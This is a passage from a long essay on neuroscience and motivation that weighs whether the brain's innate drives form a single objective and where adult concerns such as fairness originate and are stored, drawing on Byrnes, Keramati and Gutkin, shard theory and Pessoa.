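Now suppose the animal can eat and drink, one after the other. Drinking first earns 2 and then 3, while eating first earns 1 and then 4. The total is 5 either way because the animal covers the same distance. Only a discount on later rewards gives it a reason to prefer one order. With a discount factor of 0.9, drinking first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and eating first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

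Keramati and Gutkin prove a more general result. An animal that maximizes its discounted rewards will also minimize its discounted distance from the set points, added up over time. If time is continuous, the relation is:

total discounted reward = D(start) − |ln γ| × total discounted distance

Here γ is the discount, which is less than 1. The animal can't change its starting distance, so it can raise the left side only by reducing the total distance on the right. They compare this to an hour's walk on a hill between two fixed points, in which the walker wants to spend as little time as possible high up. If early minutes count for more, the walker should go straight to the bottom and stay there as long as possible.

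This is a single objective in a strong sense. The distance ranks every state of the body, and a sequence of actions that returns the body to its starting state earns no net reward before discounting.

The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises, which puzzled earlier researchers. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that animals act to reduce needs they already have. But when a cue regularly preceded an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, animals learned over eight days to counteract the cooling. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming slightly beforehand kept its total deviation from normal temperature smaller.

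The theory fits real animals less well when it comes to taste. Thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, even though both relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from their taste and smell, and that saccharin is rewarding because the estimate is wrong. To explain overeating, they add a term that makes very palatable food rewarding even when the body needs nothing. With that term, reward no longer depends only on distance from the set points. The animal could eat a rich snack, burn it off and eat another, earning a net reward on every round while its body kept returning to the same state.

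Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulations that reproduce other people's earlier results, using two adjustable exponents in the formula for distance. A later paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applies the theory to dopamine responses during salt appetite. The theory therefore covers several cases, but all of them concern bodily needs. The body has a correct temperature, but it is much harder to say what the set point would be for curiosity or revenge.

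### Hunger against the other drives

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*, put mice in situations where one need had to give way to another. They made the mice hungry either by withholding food for 24 hours or by activating AgRP neurons, the hypothalamic cells that promote feeding. Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) describes the main comparisons:

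| Hunger against | What hungry mice did | What mice that weren't hungry did |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Ate more, at the expense of drinking | Ate less, when they were thirsty |
| Anxiety | Spent more time in the exposed center of an arena if food was there | Stayed in the corners |
| Fear of predators | Spent more time in a chamber that smelled of fox if food was there | Stayed in the unscented chamber |
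| Loneliness, after isolation | Shifted toward a chamber with food | Strongly preferred the chamber with another mouse |

Medical Xpress reports that hunger may be at the top of a hierarchy of motives. The comparisons can't establish that, because the result must depend on how severe each need is. A mouse that has gone a day without food might well choose differently if it had also gone a day without water, or if a real fox were present.

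According to the paper's abstract, hunger often suppressed the other drives only when food was accessible. A fixed order of priority can't explain this, since hunger would then outrank fear whether or not there was food. The mice seem to have weighed their need against what they could gain by acting on it.

That is broadly what a common currency predicts, but it doesn't confirm Keramati and Gutkin's formula. In their theory, hunger lowers the reward of a drink even when no food is present. A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty should still drink if it has only water, because a reward of 2 is better than nothing, but it should work less hard for the water than a mouse that is only thirsty. Experimenters could test this by raising the number of lever presses required for each sip.

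The drives are also less separate than they would be in a simple bundle. Burnett and colleagues found that AgRP neurons respond both when a mouse finds food and when it investigates another mouse. Michael Krashes, who led the research, suspects that the hungry mouse treats the other animal as a competitor. Some of the weighing between drives may also happen outside the hypothalamus. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* attributes part of the shift toward feeding to changing connections in a group of structures related to the amygdala. These structures are among the hardest to assign to either subsystem.

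### Different signals in dopamine neurons

If the brain has a single currency for value, one might expect all dopamine neurons to broadcast the same number. In the classic theory, that number was a reward prediction error, which the neurons sent to large areas of the brain.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, call the original prediction error theory of dopamine "probably too simple". Dopamine also rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action the animal takes. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports of mammalian dopamine neurons that respond specifically to good events, bad events, novelty or threat.

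Some of this variety may be compatible with a single number. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts how Ben Engelhard brought puzzling data from mice to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton. The mice had run down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides, and earned water by turning toward the side with more towers. The data came from 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice. As the mice ran, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position, the angle of its view or the towers on one side. But when the water arrived, the neurons responded in much the same way.

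Daw, Engelhard and their colleagues later proposed an explanation. The brain might estimate value by adding up contributions from many features of the situation, with each dopamine neuron reporting only the error for its own feature:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(t+1) − φᵢ(t)]

Here φᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, wᵢ is how much the feature contributes to value, and N is the number of features. While the mouse is running, r is zero and the neurons differ because their features differ. When the water comes, they all share the same r. If one neuron has an error of +0.3 for a tower on the left and another has an error of −0.1 for the mouse's position, their combined error is +0.2. The separate errors for all the features add up to the ordinary δ.

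A tower on the side that is already ahead makes a correct choice more likely, so the explanation predicts that it will produce a bigger response than a tower on the side that is behind. The team's recordings showed this difference in neurons that responded to towers, which would not happen if the response were purely visual. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found visual signals in dopamine neurons that fit the proposal, though it notes that the signals might come from the superior colliculus instead.

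So neurons with different signals can each contribute to one objective. But the mice in the corridor worked only for water, so the experiment can't show whether food, water and company are valued on the same scale. The proposal also doesn't explain why dopamine neurons in some areas respond differently to punishment. A better test would record the same neurons in a mouse that is hungry, thirsty and lonely, and check whether the size of the burst for each reward matches how hard the mouse will work for it.

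### One learner or several

Even if an animal compares its needs on a common scale when it chooses, it might still learn about each need separately. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives (2022)* compares two designs. In one, a single learner receives a combined reward for keeping all the needs near their set points. In the other, each need has its own learner and its own reward. Each learner rates the possible actions, and a separate step combines the ratings to choose an action.

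Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The food learner rates left at 5 and right at 2, and the water learner rates left at 1 and right at 3. If the agent adds the ratings, left wins by 6 to 5. The water learner then learns about a path it would not have chosen, so the agent explores without a special instruction to do so.

Zack Dulberg and his colleagues developed this idea in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023). *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that their sub-agents each learn about one need and compete when the agent selects an action. Dulberg's team found that the divided agent explored and adjusted to a changing environment better than a single learner did. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), the divided agent could keep several bodily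 variables in balance, and its sub-agents developed distinct policies.

These simulations show that a brain could work this way and might benefit from it, but not that any brain does. Dividing the learner also doesn't necessarily divide the objective. If each learner correctly predicts its own future reward given what the whole agent will do, their predictions add up to what a single learner would predict for the summed rewards. The two designs give different results when each learner predicts its reward as if it will make all the later choices itself. The summed predictions are then too high, because the food learner and the water learner can't both make those choices.

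### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes combines the two views by accepting a long list of innate drives and many training signals, but only one valence for each thought. A thought needs a single valence because it must either continue or be replaced. Many of the other signals don't need to be combined, since a person can salivate and have a racing heart at the same time.

In his account, each drive could have its own learned predictor of how much that drive will contribute to valence. The Steering Subsystem combines the contributions by an innate rule, which he says might be as simple as a weighted average. Suppose someone thinks of walking through the rain to see a friend. The drive for company contributes +0.8 and the dislike of cold contributes −0.5. With equal weights, the average is +0.15, so the person keeps the plan. If a fever triples the weight on cold, the average becomes (0.8 − 1.5)/4,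 or about −0.18, and the person drops it.

Byrnes thinks much of the variation in human personality comes from differences in these weights. He doesn't expect the weights to correspond neatly to traits such as extraversion, because two people may be outgoing for different innate reasons.

Weights that change with the state of the body can still fit a single objective. "Eat when hungry and rest when tired" can be one consistent policy, and Keramati and Gutkin's agent follows something like it. A single objective is harder to defend when today's state affects how a person evaluates next week's outcomes. Someone who shops while hungry may buy far too much food for the days ahead. Byrnes's nauseous caller has a similar problem when he orders a cake for next week. The cake and the occasion are the same whenever he phones, but the valence of ordering the cake depends on how his stomach feels during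 the call.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Byrnes also holds that valence attaches to thoughts, and a thought never describes an outcome completely. People notice some features of a plan and ignore others, so the same outcome can be appealing under one description and unappealing under another.

He illustrates this with a choice of prizes: (A) five lovely plates, (B) five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, or (C) five plates that are just OK. Some people might choose B over A because it has more plates, and C over B because its plates are better on average, yet they would choose A over C. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

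This can happen even though each comparison uses a single number. Suppose a lovely plate scores 10 for quality, an OK plate 6 and an ugly plate 1.

| Comparison | What the person notices | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Number of plates | A: 5, B: 15 | B |
| B or C | Average quality | B: 4, C: 6 | C |
| C or A | Average quality | C: 6, A: 10 | A |

The person's preferences form a circle because what they notice depends on which pair they are offered. If they used either measure throughout, there would be no circle. If they would pay a dollar for each swap, they could go from A to B to C and back to A, and end up with the plates they started with and three dollars less.

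A commenter objected that nobody should choose C over B, since B contains five plates that are better than anything in C. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of splitting up the set. If the good plates were mixed in with chipped and cracked ones of the same design, people might see a set they couldn't eat from. As far as he knows, nobody has run this exact experiment. He based it on a similar case in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The psychologist Christopher Hsee found that people who saw only one set of dishes offered less for a large set with some broken pieces than for a smaller intact one, although the large set contained everything in the small one and more. People who saw both sets together did not make this mistake. Hsee found a reversal between two ways of presenting the sets, not a full circle of preferences, but his result shows the same dependence on what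 people notice.

The Steering Subsystem could apply the same rule each time and still produce the circle, because the rule responds to the Thought Assessors' summary of a thought and not to the plates themselves. The circle doesn't come from a conflict between innate drives such as hunger and thirst, since even an animal with a single drive could have circular preferences if its attention shifted from one comparison to the next.

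People often correct such circles once they notice them. Byrnes suggests that they come to dislike working against themselves and gradually build habits of catching it. He compares this to traders who make a market's prices more consistent by looking for mismatches to exploit.

### One number or one ranking

"Single objective" can therefore mean two things. The weaker meaning is that the brain produces one number at each moment, which determines whether the animal continues what it is doing. The stronger meaning is that the brain ranks outcomes consistently, so that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C, regardless of how the outcomes are described or what state the animal is in when it chooses.

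MuZero's reward function for chess meets the stronger standard because it ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, whatever the program is examining.

The brain probably has something close to the weaker kind. Animals settle conflicts between their needs in ways that depend on what is available, and many dopamine neurons respond alike to reward. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't establish that all the drives meet in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

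There is much less reason to think that the brain has a single objective in the stronger sense, which is the one that matters for a goal module. Keramati and Gutkin's distance comes closest, but it covers only bodily needs and doesn't hold for palatable food. How people rank most options can change with their present state and with what they happen to notice. The Steering Subsystem therefore fails the single-objective test in this stronger sense. It supplies reactions from which a person might build consistent preferences, but the person has to build them, and the habits that make this possible are learned.

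## Where adult concerns such as fairness come from and where they are held

An innate circuit can respond to salt directly because the tongue detects it, but no organ detects fairness. Someone dividing a bonus with a colleague can want a fair split only if they have some idea of who did which work and what people usually owe each other, and those ideas belong to the world model. This makes fairness a hard case for Byrnes's claim that every goal starts in the Steering Subsystem. The tests of origin and storage also give different results for fairness.

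### Three arguments for an innate origin

Byrnes thinks that friendship and justice, like the hunger striker's wish for freedom, come from innate drives. He gives three reasons, from AI, philosophy and research on rodents.

For the first, he imagines that MuZero's reward function returns zero for every outcome. He says the program would then produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This is good evidence that such an agent needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. MuZero's chess reward depends only on the result of the game, yet the trained program protects its queen. Similarly, a person whose only drives were to eat and avoid pain might learn to value fair dealing because cheats end up hungry or hurt.

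Setting every reward to zero also removes, all at once, everything the agent might have pursued, whereas the origin test is whether differences in the Steering Subsystem lead to differences in what people pursue. Byrnes's closest evidence is that high-functioning psychopaths can correctly answer questions about honor and justice, although neither motivates them.

The philosophical argument relies on Hume's law, which holds that no set of statements about what is the case implies a statement about what ought to be. Byrnes says that without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could only learn to predict sensory input, so it would have any number of "is" statements and no "ought". He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's law, but the law would not settle the matter even if everyone did. It is about which conclusions follow logically, and a brain can acquire a desire without inferring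 it from anything. For example, a tumor might give somebody a craving.

Byrnes instead needs the causal claim that learning to predict the world will never make one plan more attractive than another. This is plausible, but there could be exceptions. If children automatically acted out whatever they predicted, a child who had only ever seen cakes cut evenly might cut them evenly too, without any reward for doing so.

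Curiosity is a more realistic exception. A reader suggested to Byrnes that it might arise from the organization of the cortex itself, as a motive to reduce prediction errors. Byrnes replied that learning from errors is different from wanting to avoid them, since a network can adjust its connections after every mistake without any preference for being right. People also seek out novelty instead of staying in dark rooms, where they would make few prediction errors. But he accepts that the cortex sends signals about its own activity to the circuits that calculate reward. He concedes that assigning such a connection to the cortex or the brainstem is somewhat arbitrary, though assigning it to the brainstem has made more sense in every example he has seen. Whether curiosity starts in the Steering Subsystem therefore depends partly on how one classifies that connection.

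The third argument is that researchers have been as successful at finding cells for parenting and social contact in the rodent hypothalamus as they have been at finding cells for aggression. Byrnes fully expects the same to be true of people. The experiments on pups and isolated mice support him about rodents, and they count against the idea that selfish urges come from the hypothalamus and kind ones from the cortex. But a mouse can groom a pup without comparing one animal's share with another's. To account for fairness, Byrnes has to explain how an innate circuit could respond to another person's situation.

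### Reading another person's feelings

He admits that this problem had stumped him since 2019. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post in his 2022 series, aimed only to illustrate the kinds of algorithm that might be involved. He proposed a definite circuit two years later in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It has four ingredients:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a human being. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
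2. Learned predictors come to trigger the same signal when the person is absent, so the thought of a friend abroad can switch it on.
3. The Steering Subsystem influences what the brain attends to and when its predictors learn. If a spider interrupts a daydream about Taylor Swift, attention moves to the spider before the predictors update, so the fright becomes attached to spiders and not to Taylor Swift.
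4. On noticing a person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, which lets it represent how the other person feels.

Most of the explanation depends on the fourth ingredient. The cortex learns concepts of feelings, such as disappointment, from signals from the body. A predictor then learns that when the concept of disappointment is active, the body is usually in the corresponding state. Suppose the person dividing the bonus looks up at the colleague. For a fraction of a second, the active concepts of feelings no longer have to match the person's own body, so they can match the rest of the scene, which is about the colleague. If she looks disappointed, the concept of disappointment becomes active and the predictor signals displeasure. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is also on, an innate circuit can treat the displeasure as hers.

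The predictor must not learn during these moments. Her disappointment doesn't come with any change in the observer's body, so learning would train the predictor to stop responding to her. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while the brain is attending to its own body.

This would get around the problem that the genome can't locate learned concepts. No gene would have to specify what disappointment over a bonus looks like, because the cortex learns that and the predictor translates it into a signal that every human brain has. But the circuit could respond only to feelings. If the colleague is looking at a saxophone, the circuit can't use that information, because nothing innate represents saxophones.

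Two more signals determine what the other person's feelings are worth. One records whether she seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other is physical arousal, which records how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes presents this in diagrams, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

R = f × a × p

R is the reward, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, a is arousal, and p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. Suppose the colleague is more friend than enemy (f = 0.5), matters a lot (a = 0.8) and looks disappointed (p = −0.5). The reward is −0.2, so the thought of the uneven split becomes less attractive. If she matters much less (a = 0.2), the reward is only −0.05. If she matters a lot (a = 0.8) but is a rival (f = −0.5), the reward is +0.2, and her disappointment is enjoyable.

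### From sympathy to fairness

Byrnes thinks that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. When somebody makes eye contact, the detectors respond strongly, and at that moment the other person is usually thinking about the one they are looking at. The circuit will therefore often give a reward when someone is pleased with *me*, even though it has no way to represent that fact. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the results into four kinds of reward:

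| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

He traces moral reasoning largely to the top row. When people consider a principle such as preventing suffering wherever it occurs, they notice that the thought appeals to them, and he attributes much of that appeal to sympathy.

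Sympathy alone would be a poor basis for fairness, though. A fair person gives a stranger the same share as a friend, but the circuit responds more strongly to friends and to people who seem important. Byrnes points out that sympathy can lead someone to help one person at another's expense. It would also give people some reason to slip an effective antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. He thinks approval usually prevents this.

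If so, impartiality probably depends on approval, which doesn't itself specify what people should do. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), people take their norms from those they like and admire, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Depending on whom they admire, people can become honest, ruthless, or good at skateboarding. Byrnes also suggests that people imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, and get a faint reward each time they like what they imagine. That number is a guess, but the idea would explain why someone might divide the bonus fairly even if nobody will find out.

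### How much of this anyone has tested

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the 2024 sketch goes on. He is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, feels "pretty good" about the ingredients involving attention and other people's feelings, and calls the specific social instincts he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is still a preprint. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would record whether someone is a friend or an enemy. He suspects they are two small groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

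The closest experiments involve rats. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms with them. Byrnes says that neither study requires his circuit, though the second result looks like an effect of the friend-or-enemy signal. Rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might simply find the squeak rewarding. He also couldn't immediately find any evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they dislike, though the enemy half of the circuit should produce such plans.

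Byrnes suggests looking for the "thinking of a person" signal by finding an innate face detector in the brainstem and then studying each group of cells it connects to. Another experiment could test whether a rat helps because of his proposed circuit or because it hears its companion squeak. Researchers could teach a rat that a certain light means its companion is in pain, then turn on the light when the rat can't see, hear or smell the companion. If the rat still tried to help, and silencing the proposed cells stopped it from helping without changing its response to its own pain, Byrnes's account would look much stronger.

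Byrnes has also changed the theory several times. He used to think people want approval from others in proportion to how much they admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake in the relationship, so even a boss one only mildly likes can have a strong effect. In June 2026, he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on the subject, telling readers they probably shouldn't bother with it. He hasn't checked at least one prediction of the current version, which is that people who aren't easily aroused should care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. He does not consider this a strong prediction.

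Readers have found cases that the four rewards don't obviously explain. One is the punishment of cheats, an important part of fairness. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that the wish for approval could keep punishment going but couldn't start it. People will punish a liar to show that they value honesty only if they already expect onlookers to interpret it that way, so somebody must first have punished liars for another reason.

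Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary conflicts of interest. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse by arguing for her own choice. Each may start to see the other as an enemy and want to punish her. After seeing enough quarrels like this, people learn that getting angry at a behavior shows that you dislike it. Someone who admires an honest friend can then win the friend's approval by getting angry at liars. The commenter found this plausible but wanted to know how the brain reclassifies a friend as an enemy. Byrnes hasn't worked that out in detail.

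A commenter on *Social drives 1* cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. The table, however, predicts that they would enjoy the fighter's distress. Respondents may have given the answer they thought admirable, which would fit Byrnes's account of approval. Or, as the commenter suggests, the sight of pain may briefly override the fighter's classification as an enemy.

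The other problem, which matters more for fairness, is that the urge to return a favor feels like a debt, and not much like the pleasure of being well regarded. Byrnes could say that the feeling is a poor guide to the drive behind it. He could also add another drive. In an early comment on his series, he listed "being treated fairly" and revenge among the things that the innate reward function tracks, and he still thinks that several social drives exist outside this circuit. Another drive would make fairness easier to account for, but he would then have to explain how an innate circuit detects unfair treatment.

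### Whether culture could do the work alone

Children who grow up in different societies learn different ideas about who deserves what, and innate differences between their brains probably don't explain why. Perhaps people learn fairness from their culture and need no drive for it.

A reader raised a version of this objection with Byrnes, drawing on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's theory that people acquire many of their ways of thinking, which she calls "cognitive gadgets", from their culture. The reader's example was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Infants acquire it at about 8 to 12 months, apparently without being rewarded for it. If they absorb it from adults who take it for granted, they might absorb kindness and honesty the same way.

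Byrnes doubts the example. He cites an experiment in which chicks behaved as though hidden objects still existed, although they had never met another animal or been in a situation that would have taught them this. His better reply is that adults may never consider that a cup could stop existing, but everybody knows that they could lie or take more than their share. People therefore choose honesty again and again, and they need some motive to do so.

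Byrnes claims that imitation also needs a motive. It can serve a desire the person already has, as when someone who wants an apple sees another person take one from a cabinet and looks in the same cabinet. Admiration can also create a new desire. Someone who admires the skateboarders at school may start to find skateboarding attractive in itself, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives.

This may be too strong a claim about all imitation. Children pick up the accent of the people around them, and it isn't obvious that they do so because they want to. But having an accent is different from caring about it. A person who cares about fairness will give up money for it, and exposure to fair behavior alone doesn't explain why. The reader accepted Byrnes's general point but suggested that culture might still shape social drives by setting the conditions in which children start to learn.

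*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the process by which norms spread. On this view, culture determines which behavior people approve of, and the brain's response to approval makes that behavior persist.

That leaves two explanations of why approval is rewarding. It might be rewarding by nature, as Byrnes thinks. Or a child might learn that pleased parents bring food and comfort, in which case culture could use ordinary drives without a special circuit for approval. Byrnes can point out that many adults want the good opinion of people who will never feed or comfort them, and he thinks learned desires fade once they stop predicting reward. But approval brings practical benefits throughout most people's lives,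 so it rarely stops predicting reward for long enough to show whether the desire for it would fade.

The Steering Subsystem therefore probably passes the origin test, but it supplies less content than the phrase "innate sense of fairness" suggests. People would be unlikely to care about fairness without innate drives, and differences in those drives probably affect how much they care, but the drives don't determine what counts as fair. Two children with identical drives could come to admire different people, and one might grow up thinking that shares should be equal while the other thinks they should depend on effort or rank.

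### Where fairness is held

The storage test is easier to judge, because Byrnes's definitions nearly settle it. He uses "innate drive" only for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good as an end in itself. His examples are world peace and a nap.

He also thinks that nobody can like something they have no concept of. A reader asked whether a cat lover already likes a kind of cat they have never met or heard of. Byrnes said no, though they would like it if they came across it. He added that it might seem odd to ask someone whether they already liked their boyfriend a year before they first became aware of him. By the same reasoning, a toddler who already has the drive that makes cake or a parent's smile rewarding could be pleased by an equal share of cake without yet caring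 about fairness.

Once the concern exists, the concept of fairness is in the cortex, and the learned connection that makes fair plans attractive is mostly in the striatum. Both are in the Learning Subsystem. When the person with the bonus thinks of keeping 70%, the striatum predicts a negative valence. If the hypothalamus and brainstem receive no independent evidence, they use the prediction, and the person thinks of something else. The signal that ends the thought comes from the Steering Subsystem but carries learned information.

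A reader asked Byrnes to confirm that, when the Steering Subsystem defers, all the information that directs thought comes from the learned side, even if the signal passes through the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes answered "basically yes", within the limits of a simplified model. He noted that the brain can accept one prediction while overriding another, so a person's valence might follow what they have learned while their goosebumps don't.

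He doubts that the choice between accepting and overriding is all or nothing. The Steering Subsystem might average the two:

actual valence = w × predicted valence + (1 − w) × innate evaluation

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the Steering Subsystem gives to the learned prediction, and the innate evaluation gets the rest. Suppose a hungry person could take someone else's lunch. They have learned to dislike stealing, so the predicted valence is −0.6, but the innate evaluation of food is +0.4. If w is 0.8, the actual valence is −0.48 + 0.08 = −0.40, and they leave the lunch alone. If extreme hunger lowers w to 0.3, the actual valence is −0.18 + 0.28 = +0.10, and they take it, even though their learned dislike of stealing hasn't changed. For most questions of fairness w is presumably high, since the hypothalamus receives little direct information about who deserves a bonus.

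The innate circuit behind social rewards, which responds to the colleague's disappointment, also relies on learned predictors. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realizes an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment. The reward arrives at that moment, although only the person's thoughts have changed. He believes the brain needs rewards that depend on thoughts, because if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. So even when the Steering Subsystem overrides the predicted valence for the sake of a friend, it depends on the Learning Subsystem to identify the friend and recognize that she is upset.

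The Steering Subsystem therefore fails the storage test for fairness. At most, it stores general rules, such as "it is good when a friend is pleased". These rules contain nothing about bonuses, shares or effort, and they are not enough on their own to predict how a particular adult would divide the money.

### Values that reward has shaped

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which centers on learned values and starts from assumptions close to Byrnes's. They think the cortex mostly learns from scratch, by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement from fairly simple innate reward circuits. A reward strengthens whatever mental activity led up to it. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

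When a toddler grabs a cup of juice and enjoys it, the reward at first strengthens only the tendency, or shard, to reach for juice that is in sight. As the child's world model improves, the same shard can favor a plan to walk to the kitchen for juice. Other shards form around playing or pleasing a parent, and an adult's decisions depend on which shards the situation activates. This account fits well with how unevenly people apply their values. Someone may be scrupulous about splitting a restaurant bill but not notice who does the housework, perhaps because behaving fairly brought them rewards only in the first setting.

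In shard theory, reward explains how a value formed but need not be what the person wants. A person may know that heroin would give them an intense reward and still refuse to try it, because they judge the plan by what they value now, such as their health and their family. This refusal would be hard to explain if people pursued reward itself. Byrnes's model has the same consequence because it attaches valence to concepts, and the concept of taking heroin can have a negative valence before the person has tried it.

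Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome can't specify where learned concepts will be stored in the brain. He concludes that the genome specifies relatively simple machinery, such as the layout of the learning systems and their settings, and that complex values develop from it. Byrnes agrees about the difficulty, but he proposes a social circuit much more elaborate than a reward for sugar. He thinks this circuit shows how the genome could produce a specific social motive without specifying where the concept is stored.

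The desire for status is a good test. A critic predicted that Byrnes would point to innate cues, such as how long other people look at someone, and objected that people also seek prestige on internet forums, where nobody sees anyone's face. Byrnes replied that sensory cues are involved only indirectly. On his account, the learning has to start with people who meet in person, and learned predictors can then extend the reward to readers whom the writer will never meet. The genome would then make people want status without containing any description of it. A commenter on Turner's essay remarked that one person's "roundabout methods" may be another's "directly specifying", and this part of the disagreement seems to be mostly about words.

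*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. If differences in values are partly genetic, it may seem that the genome must specify the values. Turner answered a similar objection by pointing out that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, although evolution is unlikely to have built mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain areas learn. This is a fair reply, but it weakens Byrnes's argument that heritability is a reason to attribute personality differences to the strength of innate drives. Heritability alone can't show whether the relevant genes act on the drives or on learning.

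Byrnes and shard theory may differ more about how long a learned value can outlast the rewards that created it. Byrnes says desires persist only if they match a lasting pattern in the reward function, and that the brain promptly unlearns the rest. Shard theory makes it easier to see how a value could last, because a person who values fairness will tend to choose friends and jobs that keep rewarding it.

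Byrnes's word "promptly" also seems too strong for his own model. When the Steering Subsystem accepts a predicted valence, it adds no evidence that the prediction is wrong. A value could therefore survive for years if the person rarely met a situation that triggered an override. This is especially likely for a value like fairness, which the hypothalamus can't check.

Researchers could study people who move from a workplace that admires fair dealing to one that admires ruthlessness, and see how they divide money when nobody will know what they chose. If they soon became less fair, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's view that values need continuing support from reward. If they stayed fair for years, Byrnes could still say they were imagining their old colleagues' approval, so the researchers would also need to find out whose opinion the participants had in mind.

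## Whether the two subsystems can be separated at all

Anyone who claims that a concern for fairness starts in the Steering Subsystem and ends up in the Learning Subsystem has to be able to tell the two apart. Some neuroscientists' views suggest that nobody can, though some of their reasons are much stronger objections to Byrnes's division than others.

### Pessoa's case for integration

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, thinks researchers have been wrong to sort brain regions into emotional and cognitive ones. In *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2015), he treats "emotion" and "cognition" as labels for kinds of behavior that don't correspond to separate parts of the brain. In one experiment he cites, volunteers lay in a scanner with one foot in a box and watched a video of a tarantula that seemed to be in the same box. As the spider came closer, the threat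 increased activity in an upper part of the frontal lobes that is considered cognitive and belongs to the brain's attention network.

Pessoa's case rests mostly on anatomy. In *Refocusing neuroscience*, Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022) trace connections between the basolateral amygdala and all four divisions of the pallium, the tissue that gives rise to the cortex. These connections reach areas involved in smell, memory, planning and bodily sensation. They conclude that the basolateral amygdala is a hub, a region with unusually wide connections, and that "danger detector" is a poor description of it.

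Nearly the whole cortex sends fibers to the striatum. Signals pass from there to the pallidum, then to the thalamus and back to the cortex, forming a loop. Anatomists in the 1980s thought that many such loops ran in parallel with little contact between them, but Pessoa and his colleagues describe many places where the loops meet. In a similar loop, the central amygdala takes the place of the striatum, and signals pass through a small hub called the paraventricular thalamus. This hub receives signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. Most of its cells send fibers to the nucleus accumbens, and most of those fibers branch to other targets, such as the central amygdala, so a single cell can influence two loops at once.

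Pessoa, Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Neural architecture of the vertebrate brain*, identify large systems of this kind across vertebrates, linking the midbrain and hypothalamus with the thalamus, basal ganglia and amygdala. They infer that cognition, emotion and motivation "cannot be separated". The hypothalamus is also not the only region that controls the body. Pessoa (2017) notes in *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* that the cingulate cortex also sends fibers to the centers that regulate the internal organs, and that stimulating it can affect almost every automatic bodily function.

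The same paper reports that when experimenters temporarily inactivated the amygdala in monkeys, activity became less coordinated among other regions, including several in the frontal lobes. If losing one region changes how the others work together, it is risky to infer from the loss what that region does by itself. Pessoa thinks that functions belong to coalitions of regions, which form and dissolve as the situation changes, and that one region can belong to several coalitions at once.

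For Byrnes's model, this would mean that the hypothalamus and brainstem don't contain a reward function. Wanting something would be an activity of the whole network, so any division of the network would split that activity between the parts.

### Coupled parts with different jobs

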